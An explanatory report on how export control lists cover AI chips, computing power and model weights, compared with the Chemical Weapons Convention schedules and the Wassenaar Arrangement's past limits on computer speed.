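# Control Lists and Schedules for AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Weights

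## What a control list does and which AI items it can name

A control list is a legal list of goods, software and technology whose export or transfer needs government permission. Governments keep such lists for firearms, nuclear equipment and toxic chemicals, among other things. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the Commerce Control List. Since October 2022, that list has covered the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Each entry describes an item, usually by properties that someone can measure or look up. Anyone who wants to ship something that fits the description has legal duties.

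Suppose a distributor in California gets an order from Shanghai for a batch of data-centre processors. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed as 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The distributor multiplies 300 by 16 to get the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is 4,800. The order needs a licence because the entry for the fastest AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. The arithmetic is a worked example from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list. The distributor can do it without asking what the buyer plans to do with the chips. For a slightly slower chip, the distributor would also need to know the chip's area, because the entry also covers chips that are fast for their size.

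The distributor's processor is a dual-use item, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the list.) The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that AI models trained on fast chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools. The regulations use a system of permissions because a ban would stop a great deal of harmless trade, while free sale would arm rivals. They also cover any other item that warrants control and that no other US agency controls exclusively. Items without their own entry on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, which includes BB guns. Exporters can ship most EAR99 items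 without a licence.

### What people mean when they say a chip is "banned"

The control list entry, the licence requirement, the licensing policy and the exceptions are separate decisions in the regulations, and calling a chip "banned" or "allowed" for China combines them.

Each entry describes an item and has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), with a fixed structure. AI chips are in 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, one of the ten categories that the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists, from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion systems and space vehicles (9). The A stands for physical equipment (D stands for software and E for technology), and the last digits identify the entry within its group. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the fastest chips, .b covers a slower band, and .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside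 an AI processor.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going and to whom. Within 3A090, for example, the August 2026 text required a licence for memory under paragraph .c only for Macau and the countries of Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. Paragraph .b also covered the United Arab Emirates and two more country groups, with some allies exempt, and paragraph .a applied worldwide. The buyer's ownership matters as well as its address. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country even when they operate elsewhere.

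The worldwide requirement for .a shows that the printed law can include requirements that BIS does not enforce. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the code until an interim final rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule also created a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that BIS receives monthly reports.

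A licence requirement only obliges the exporter to apply for a licence. Licensing policy guides how officials decide, and the regulations set it out separately from the requirements, as eCFR's *Regional stability* shows. The policy may be a presumption of denial, a case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which 3A090.a begins, so the H200 remained a listed chip and still needed a licence. Case-by-case review also came with conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau not exceed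 half of what the maker had shipped to customers in the United States. Re-exports of the same chip from a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

A licence exception lets an exporter ship a listed item without applying for a licence, on stated terms. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers chips that have a TPP of 4,800 or more and are not designed or marketed for data centres. An exclusion takes an item out of the entry altogether. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres are outside 3A090.a and .b, whatever their performance density, so their sellers don't need an exception.

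### Four ways to describe an item

Listing by name works well for chemicals, because a molecule is the same whoever makes it. The American list gives the chemical's name and Chemical Abstracts Service registry number, but coverage depends on the structural formula, since different forms of one chemical can have different numbers. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention also name many of their chemicals. Listing by name works badly for chips, because their makers release new models every year or two. An entry that named the H100 would not have covered the H200.

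Listing items by measured property avoids this. Frequency changers, for example, drive motors at precise speeds, including the motors of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The American entry covers a frequency changer, whatever it is called, only if it delivers at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power, runs at 600 hertz or more and holds its frequency to better than 0.2 per cent. According to a note to the entry, equipment sold as AC power supplies or variable speed drives may meet the description. The TPP threshold in 3A090 also uses a measured property.

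Sometimes the person who must apply the rule cannot know the property it depends on. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, may have no reliable figure for how fast a finished chip will run, but it knows how it made the chip. BIS therefore lists by manufacturing process here. It has foundries presume that certain logic chips from the "16/14 nanometre" generation of manufacturing or later are data-centre chips under 3A090.a. A foundry can rebut the presumption, for example with a data sheet from an approved designer.

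An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do. Under a new one in the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that listed chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing access to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips the customer can access. The supplier therefore needs records of its customer's customers and their owners, whereas the California distributor needed a data sheet. According to National Law Review, a data centre's failure to supply this information is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

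Lists and end-use controls overlap. According to Crowell & Moring, the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters entered the regulations in November 2023 as an end-use control, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into the list-based part for the fastest chips. Entry 3A090 also depends partly on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", which no instrument can measure. 3A090 can therefore cover one chip and not another with the same TPP of 3,000 and the same density, because one manufacturer sells to cloud companies and the other to gamers.

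### From the factory to the weights

Making an AI system takes several stages, and a control list can cover items at any of them. Factories use specialised equipment to make chips. Operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster, usually in one data centre. A developer uses the cluster for a training run, in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes them as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs in response to inputs. Anyone who has the weights, the accompanying code and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

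The unit that links these stages is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a whole training run. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number it works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so many chips double their speed when the bit length halves. TPP multiplies speed by bit length to cancel this out, so a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 4,800 at either length.

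Some arithmetic shows how far apart the links are. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, or roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in January 2025 to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large clusters, it listed the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The 750 chips, running nonstop at full speed, would need a little over four years to perform that many. Finishing in a hundred days would take more than 11,000 such chips, and considerably more in practice, since real training runs do not keep chips at their theoretical peak.

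*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, argues for focusing on computing power because it is physical, so governments can restrict it. Large clusters are also conspicuous, the quantity of computing power is measurable, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Model weights are too, because they are a computer file. BIS removed its entry for weights, 4E091, in the November 2026 rule.

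The Commerce Control List covers commodities, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a cluster abroad receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the service of providing computing capacity was therefore not subject to the regulations. It seemed that companies that could not buy listed chips could lawfully rent them in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this.

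### Five tests for an entry

Whichever link in the chain an entry names, its parameter has to be measurable. TPP does well here because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed the details that a manufacturer might dispute. The speed is the theoretical peak, taken from the highest claim in the maker's own literature, and it excludes gains from the shortcuts that some chips use on matrices full of zeros. BIS settled on this text after commenters on the 2022 version warned that firms unable to follow it would "over-comply" and refuse lawful sales. BIS denied that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculation in 3A090. Nothing comparable exists for models, at the other end of the chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them.

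Outsiders cannot necessarily check a number that the exporter can calculate, because a data sheet is only the manufacturer's claim. For the H200-class exports of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security required confirmation by a US-headquartered testing laboratory with no financial interest in the sale, using a sample the laboratory picked itself. Checking is harder between rival states. The UN brief lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that verifiers can confirm now or soon. Expert estimates for building verification into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

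Speed is only a proxy for danger, so a control list based on it can over-capture, by listing items that pose no relevant risk, or under-capture, by failing to list items that do. Data centres that recommend products to shoppers use the same fast chips as a weapons laboratory might, and the November 2026 rule needed an exclusion for commercial recommender systems. A limit on TPP alone can under-capture because it ignores memory. The H100 and H200 have about the same TPP, but the H200's faster memory makes it the better chip for running large models. The January rule limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which suggests that BIS did not think speed alone was enough.

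Manufacturers can design a product to fall just below a threshold. In a simple case, a maker of frequency changers sells a capable device with software that holds it under the limit. A separate entry, 3D202, therefore covers software that releases the full performance. For chips that handle several bit lengths, only the highest TPP counts, so a maker cannot use a lower one. The 12-million limit applies to linked data centres together because an operator might otherwise split a large cluster between two sites.

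Last, a threshold has to stay meaningful over time. According to the UN brief, training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months over the past decade, which amounts to a thousandfold increase in five years. Some American provisions expire. For example, entries in the temporary 0Y521 series, which covers technologies that the government has not yet classified, lapse after one year unless BIS extends them or writes a permanent entry. Most provisions have no expiry date. In August 2026, entry 3A991 still listed microprocessors with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, about a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary phone's processor.

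## How the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a 1993 treaty that took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and opens the chemical industry to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. The treaty's Annex on Chemicals is a control list in three tiers, called schedules. While the Commerce Control List determines which exports need a licence, the schedules also determine how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may hold, which factories must report their output and which ones inspectors may visit.

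### Purpose makes a chemical a weapon

The ban applies whether or not a chemical is on the schedules. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the current text of the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on their life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

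A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore not a chemical weapon, but the same chlorine becomes one if a militia packs it into bombs. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The condition about quantities prevents a government from justifying fifty tonnes of nerve agent as medical research.

Inspectors cannot check what every chemical in the world is intended for, so the schedules give them a shorter list to watch. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

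### How a chemical gets into a schedule

The annex has guidelines for each schedule, which member states must take into account when they consider whether to list a chemical. The guidelines contain no numbers, such as a lethal dose at which a chemical qualifies.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no permitted use. A chemical can be listed because it has a history as a weapon, is extremely toxic, is the last precursor before a finished Schedule 1 agent, or is close in structure to a chemical already in Schedule 1 and expected to have similar properties. The schedule includes sarin, sulfur mustard and ricin, a poison from castor beans.

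Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and important precursors that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The grounds for listing a chemical in Schedule 3 are similar and include past use as a weapon, but Schedule 3 can include chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities.

A chemical's tier depends on its commercial use as well as its toxicity. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, and hydrogen cyanide can kill within minutes, yet both are in Schedule 3 because manufacturers need them in large quantities. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes the schedules as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. The drafters could therefore list a dangerous but useful chemical without stopping trade in it, by giving it a lower tier and a higher threshold. In the list of computer chips, the two bands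 of 3A090 come close to this arrangement but do not quite match it.

### Limits and thresholds

Once a chemical is listed, the requirements depend mostly on quantity. The table gives the main figures in the treaty text, with thresholds per plant site and per year. BZ, the one chemical with an asterisk in Schedule 2, is an incapacitating agent.

| Chemicals | What counts | Production limit | Declaration | Routine inspection |
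|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production, acquisition and stocks | 1 tonne per country, both held at any time and acquired in any year | All approved production facilities; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, part A, with asterisk (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | None | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
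| Schedule 2, part A, other toxic chemicals | Same | None | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B, precursors | Same | None | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | None | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical | Above 200 tonnes in total of chemicals over the 30-tonne threshold |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | None | Above 200 tonnes in total | Above 200 tonnes in total |
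| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | None | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical in one or more plants | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical in a plant |

Schedule 1 is the only tier with a cap on production. A country that makes these chemicals must do so mainly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the combined volume of all vessels over 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. Inspectors can measure the vessels on site, so the rule limits what the facility could make as well as what it reports making. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each.

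A country must notify the OPCW 30 days before it sends a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. This rule caused trouble for the legitimate trade in saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for diagnostic work. Since October 1999, countries sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes have only had to notify the OPCW by the time of transfer.

The rows for unscheduled chemicals concern the factory more than the product. According to the UK government, the treaty covers plants that make organic chemicals (compounds of carbon) because they can often switch to making something else. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. This part of the regime covers many ordinary industrial sites. In the latest year of a chart by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, 574 of the country's 655 declared facilities were in this class.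 The treaty limits combined annual inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites in a country to three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. With 613 facilities in these two classes combined, India would have at most 20 inspections a year, or one per facility about every thirty years.

Many everyday products contain a little of a scheduled chemical. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and present in enough weight, to pose a risk. Factory managers need a numerical limit to apply that test. OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) recalled that member states had to adopt guidelines. At their next regular session, member states settled the easier part, and an OPCW decision exempts mixtures with 30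 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor.

Member states did not agree on low-concentration limits for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 until December 2009, when they adopted OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009). They were to apply these limits as soon as practicable, but OPCW was still tracking governments' progress more than fifteen years later in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025). Unscheduled organic chemicals have no low-concentration threshold, according to NACWC.

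### From a factory's output to its legal duties

Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in making inks and dyes, is also a precursor of sulfur mustard and is listed in part B of Schedule 2. Suppose a factory makes 6 tonnes of it in a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives the steps that follow.

Six tonnes is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold, so the factory reports to its government, which must send a declaration to the OPCW within 90 days after the end of the year. In the United States, companies report using a handbook from BIS (2025), the agency that also writes the chip rules. The declaration includes the site's name, owner and address, the plant's capacity, the quantity of thiodiglycol and its purposes, and any countries that received direct exports. The government also sends a forecast at least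 60 days before each year begins. If the factory then takes an unplanned order, an extra declaration is due at least five days before the work starts.

At 6 tonnes the site is still below the 10-tonne inspection threshold. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) notes that declaration thresholds are one-tenth of inspection thresholds throughout Schedule 2. The OPCW therefore learns of a plant well before it is large enough to inspect, and can track its growth.

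If output rises to 12 tonnes the next year, inspectors may then come with 48 hours' notice and stay up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree. They look at storage areas, pipes and reaction vessels, examine records, and take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They check that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are right and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. They may visit at most twice a year.

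Even if the factory cuts production to half a tonne the year after its 12-tonne year, it stays open to inspection for three more years, because both thresholds apply to the previous three calendar years as well as the coming one.

The duties also apply to the factory's customers. A company that blends 3 tonnes of pure thiodiglycol into ink must declare it, because the treaty counts blending as processing. A printer that buys the finished ink does not have to declare it, because the mixture exemption covers ink that is 20 per cent thiodiglycol. Neither the factory nor its customers may export pure thiodiglycol to a country outside the treaty.

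With 6 tonnes of phosgene, the factory would not have had to make a site declaration. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the site's total stays below the 30-tonne threshold. Only production counts in Schedule 3, so a plastics maker could also buy and use 5,000 tonnes of phosgene without a site declaration. Even above the threshold, a producer reports its output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

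### Entries for whole families

The three schedules have 47 numbered entries, but according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the OPCW's 2024 reference list contained 2,236 scheduled chemicals. The numbers differ because some entries describe a family of molecules, fixing one part of the structure and letting other parts vary.

Entry 11 of Schedule 2 is a small example of the method. Its chemicals share an aminoethanol core with two side groups on the nitrogen atom. Each side group may be methyl, ethyl, normal propyl or isopropyl, which gives ten possible combinations because the order of the two groups does not matter. The entry exempts two of these, both common industrial chemicals, and covers the other eight and their salts.

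Other families are much larger. In the entry for sarin and its relatives, one side chain can have up to ten carbon atoms, in straight, branched or ring form, so the entry covers many substances that nobody has ever made. Entry 4 of Schedule 2 covers almost any chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. It would have covered the insecticide fonofos, so the drafters exempted fonofos by name.

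Listing chemicals by family makes it hard to evade the list by modifying a molecule. A chemist who adds a carbon atom to sarin usually gets another chemical in the same entry. This approach works because molecules with similar structures often have similar effects, though not always, as the exemptions show.

A chemical's structure matters more than its registry number, as on the American list. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reports the advice of the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board that if a molecule is in a schedule, so are versions with different isotopes or a different spatial arrangement of the same atoms, whatever their registry numbers.

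### The Novichok agents

The families in Schedule 1 did not cover every nerve agent. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts that Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War, before the treaty took effect. Like sarin, Novichoks contain phosphorus, but the groups around the phosphorus atom matched none of the families. Under the treaty's wording, some Novichoks fell within the broad entry 4 of Schedule 2, as if they were precursors, and had a declaration threshold of 1 tonne, while others were in no schedule.

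In 2018, attackers used a Novichok to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed the identification of the chemical. Chemistry World points out that the attack already breached the treaty, as did the use of chlorine in Syria, although neither chemical was on the treaty's list. A factory making Novichoks for weapons would also have been illegal.

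The gap affected routine monitoring. Costanzi Research explains that listing a chemical in Schedule 1 subjects it to the treaty's strictest declaration and verification rules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families. Russia objected at first, then made its own proposal and dropped its objection. Member states adopted both proposals by consensus, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list*. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) dates the decisions to 27 November 2019.

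The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists four new entries: the two families, one further Novichok, and a group of nerve agents called carbamates, which contain no phosphorus. The new families are broader than the sarin entry, which allows up to ten carbon atoms in one side chain and limits another group to four options. The Novichok entries allow up to ten carbon atoms in several groups. The 2024 reference list included 84 chemicals from the additions.

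These were the first changes to the Annex on Chemicals since the treaty took effect 22 years earlier. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls them "a technical fix", an apt description because the ban already covered Novichoks.

### How members change the annex

A slow procedure did not cause the long gap. Amending the treaty's main articles requires a special conference at which a majority of all members vote in favour and none vote against. Every country that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

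Changes to the Annex on Chemicals follow a shorter process that does not require ratification. Any member may propose a change. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days from receipt of the proposal to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receipt to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless members choose another period. The whole process lasts 360 days if each step takes its full time.

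An objection sends a proposal to the next annual conference, which seeks consensus but may decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. A single country can therefore delay a change but not veto it. Twelve months is quick for a treaty and tolerable for chemicals, since new nerve agents are rare. Under the same procedure, a chip could easily have a successor before it was listed.

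### What chips and weights share with chemicals

Chemicals are easy to control by list because each has a fixed identity, a known toxicity and a quantity that can be weighed. A laboratory in any country can identify sarin from a sample. A gram of sarin is as dangerous now as it was when the treaty took effect in 1997, so the treaty's quantity thresholds have not become outdated the way limits on computing speed do.

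Chips, like chemicals, have a fixed identity and can be measured by quantity. Two H100s have the same design and rated speed, a laboratory can test a sample, and an inspector can count the chips in a building. A speed threshold works somewhat like an entry for a family of chemicals, since it covers a new chip whatever its maker calls it. However, chips above the threshold have only their speed in common, unlike the chemicals in a family, which tend to do harm in the same way.

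A single H100 endangers nobody, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned about what people can build with thousands of them. A chip therefore resembles thiodiglycol more than sarin, because it has a large legitimate market and the danger comes from what people make with it. Tiers and quantity thresholds suit items of this kind, and some proposed AI treaties apply them to computing power. But making mustard agent uses up the thiodiglycol, while a cluster that has trained one model can start on another the next day. A threshold on annual output would miss much of the risk, so a limit on chips also has to count existing stock.

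Model weights are harder to list this way. A computer can confirm in seconds that two files are identical, but a little further training changes many of the numbers and can leave a model that behaves almost exactly as before. An entry for the original file would not match the new one. A family entry could not solve this problem, because nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its weights the way a chemist can predict some of a molecule's properties from its structure. The American entry for weights relied instead on training compute, which describes how a developer made the file and cannot be measured from the file alone.

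Quantity limits do not work at all for model weights. A limit of a few tonnes of thiodiglycol restrains anyone who wants an arsenal, because each additional tonne takes about as much raw material as the first. But anyone with one copy of a model can make as many more as they want at almost no cost.

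## The Wassenaar Arrangement and three decades of limits on computer speed

The main international control list for electronics and computers comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is looser than the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with inspectors. Wassenaar's 42 member states agree on a common list of military and dual-use goods and apply it through their own laws. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a sale.

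Wassenaar replaced CoCom, a committee that from 1949 kept Western technology out of the Soviet bloc. CoCom could stop a member's export, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. CoCom's 17 members closed it in March 1994, and 33 states, including Russia, founded Wassenaar in 1996. No Wassenaar member can overturn another's licence. A member may even sell an item that another member has just refused to sell to the same buyer, which officials call an undercut. Members must report certain sales and refusals to each other, some every six months and others within 60 days.

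Under its founding document, the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions", as the WTO notes. A group of technical experts recommends changes to the list to the plenary, a meeting of all members usually held each December. The plenary decides by consensus, so one member can block a change indefinitely. Under the chemical treaty, a two-thirds majority can overrule an objector. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to the research group CFISS. The members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan.

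### How the list covers electronics, computers and telecommunications

The dual-use list has nine categories, each divided into the same five groups: equipment, test and production machinery, materials, software and technology. The American list follows this structure, so Wassenaar's entry 4.A.3 appears there as 4A003. Category 3 covers electronics, including chips and the machines that make them. Category 4 covers computers, and its entry 4.A.3 applies to digital computers above a certain speed. Other entries cover related software and technology, and tools for "intrusion software". Category 5 has one part for telecommunications and another for information security, which mostly means encryption.

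The entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) are narrow. Optical fibre is listed only if it is more than 500 metres long and its maker specifies that it can survive a stated tensile test. The entry for internet surveillance covers only systems that analyse, extract and index traffic on a national-grade network and are also designed to search for individuals and map their relationships. A note exempts systems designed for marketing or for managing network quality. Under another note, on overlaps between categories, a standard computer that a telephone exchange cannot work without counts as part of the exchange, so Category 5 applies to it.

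A general note at the front of the list exempts much of the world's software. It exempts mass-market programs, which sellers supply from stock to anyone, in a shop, by post, by telephone or online, and which users can install without substantial help. It also exempts public-domain software, which roughly means software that anyone may pass on, and the minimum code needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised.

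This note exempts encryption software only if it is in the public domain. A programmer can therefore take an encryption program off the list by publishing it, without changing the code. Sellers of mass-market encryption products must instead rely on the separate rules in Category 5.

A similar note for technology exempts published information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Other know-how required to develop, produce or use a listed item stays controlled even when a company applies it to an unlisted product.

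### Composite Theoretical Performance

From the early 1990s, governments set limits on computer speed using Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a measure that could be applied to any maker's machines and was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate it, an exporter took each processing element's maximum operating rate, adjusted it for the length of the numbers and combined the elements by a set formula. The adjustment factor for length was one third plus the number of bits divided by 96, so an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two thirds and one on 16-bit numbers as half.

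In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. Only a few supercomputers existed at the time, and American firms made almost all of them. The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In 1996 it began varying the limit by destination, sorting countries into four tiers based on their record in non-proliferation regimes, their relations with the United States and the risk that buyers there would divert or re-export the machines.

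| Tier in 1996 | Examples | Rule for computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, Western Europe, Japan, Australia, Mexico | No licence |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa, parts of Eastern Europe | Threshold of 10,000 MTOPS, with reports on sales above it |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

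The tiers worked through a licence exception, so the control list itself could start at a lower speed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the national-security entry for computers started at 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the threshold rose to 2,000 MTOPS.

For Tier 3, the exporter had to know whether the buyer was civilian or military, which can't be determined from a computer's specifications. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two failures of these controls. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a military research institute in Changsha. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence, and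 it went back to the United States in November 1997.

Congress reacted with a law that made exporters notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Any of four government departments then had ten days to object, which would force the exporter to apply for a licence. The law also required officials to check on the computers after delivery. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. The law also slowed changes to the notification threshold, because the president had to justify an increase to Congress and then wait six months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

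### Why MTOPS stopped working

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, CTP rated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as comparable to special-order vector machines of greater military value. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many scientific calculations, while an ordinary scalar processor handles numbers one at a time.

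By the early 2000s, ordinary microprocessors had extra circuits for sound and video that performed many operations on short numbers. CTP counted these operations, and BIS estimated that this overstated a machine's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. In 2004 most new desktop computers already reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, exporting computers in that range to military users in China would have required a licence.

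Buyers could also get round a limit on single machines by linking several computers that were each below the limit when they left the United States. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were joining slower computers into clusters to gain speed. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard, but he kept them, as the law required.

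The replacements BIS considered included a simple count of processors and formulas that factored in the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. It rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar plenary replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), a trillion such operations per second after weighting. For a computer with n processors, the formula is:

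APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate, which is the number of 64-bit operations it can perform in one clock cycle divided by the length of the cycle. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. BIS chose 0.3 as a rough approximation of how non-vector machines compared with vector machines over a range of real applications.

One of BIS's examples is a dual-core Itanium, an Intel server chip, running at 4 gigahertz. BIS gives its APP as 0.0384 WT, which implies that the two cores together perform 32 operations per cycle. At four billion cycles a second, that is 128 billion operations a second, or 0.128 teraflops, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.0384. The first limit for computers was 0.75 WT, so a machine would have needed 20 of these chips to exceed it, or seven vector processors with the same peak rate.

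The count includes only processors that share memory. Under the Wassenaar note on the formula, exporters do not add up processors that communicate over a local network, through ordinary input and output connections or through software. Twenty servers with one Itanium each would therefore count as twenty computers of 0.0384 WT, even if their owner ran them as a single cluster. BIS accepted this limitation. It set the level at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of commodity machines were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world, so foreign buyers could get that much computing power without American supercomputers.

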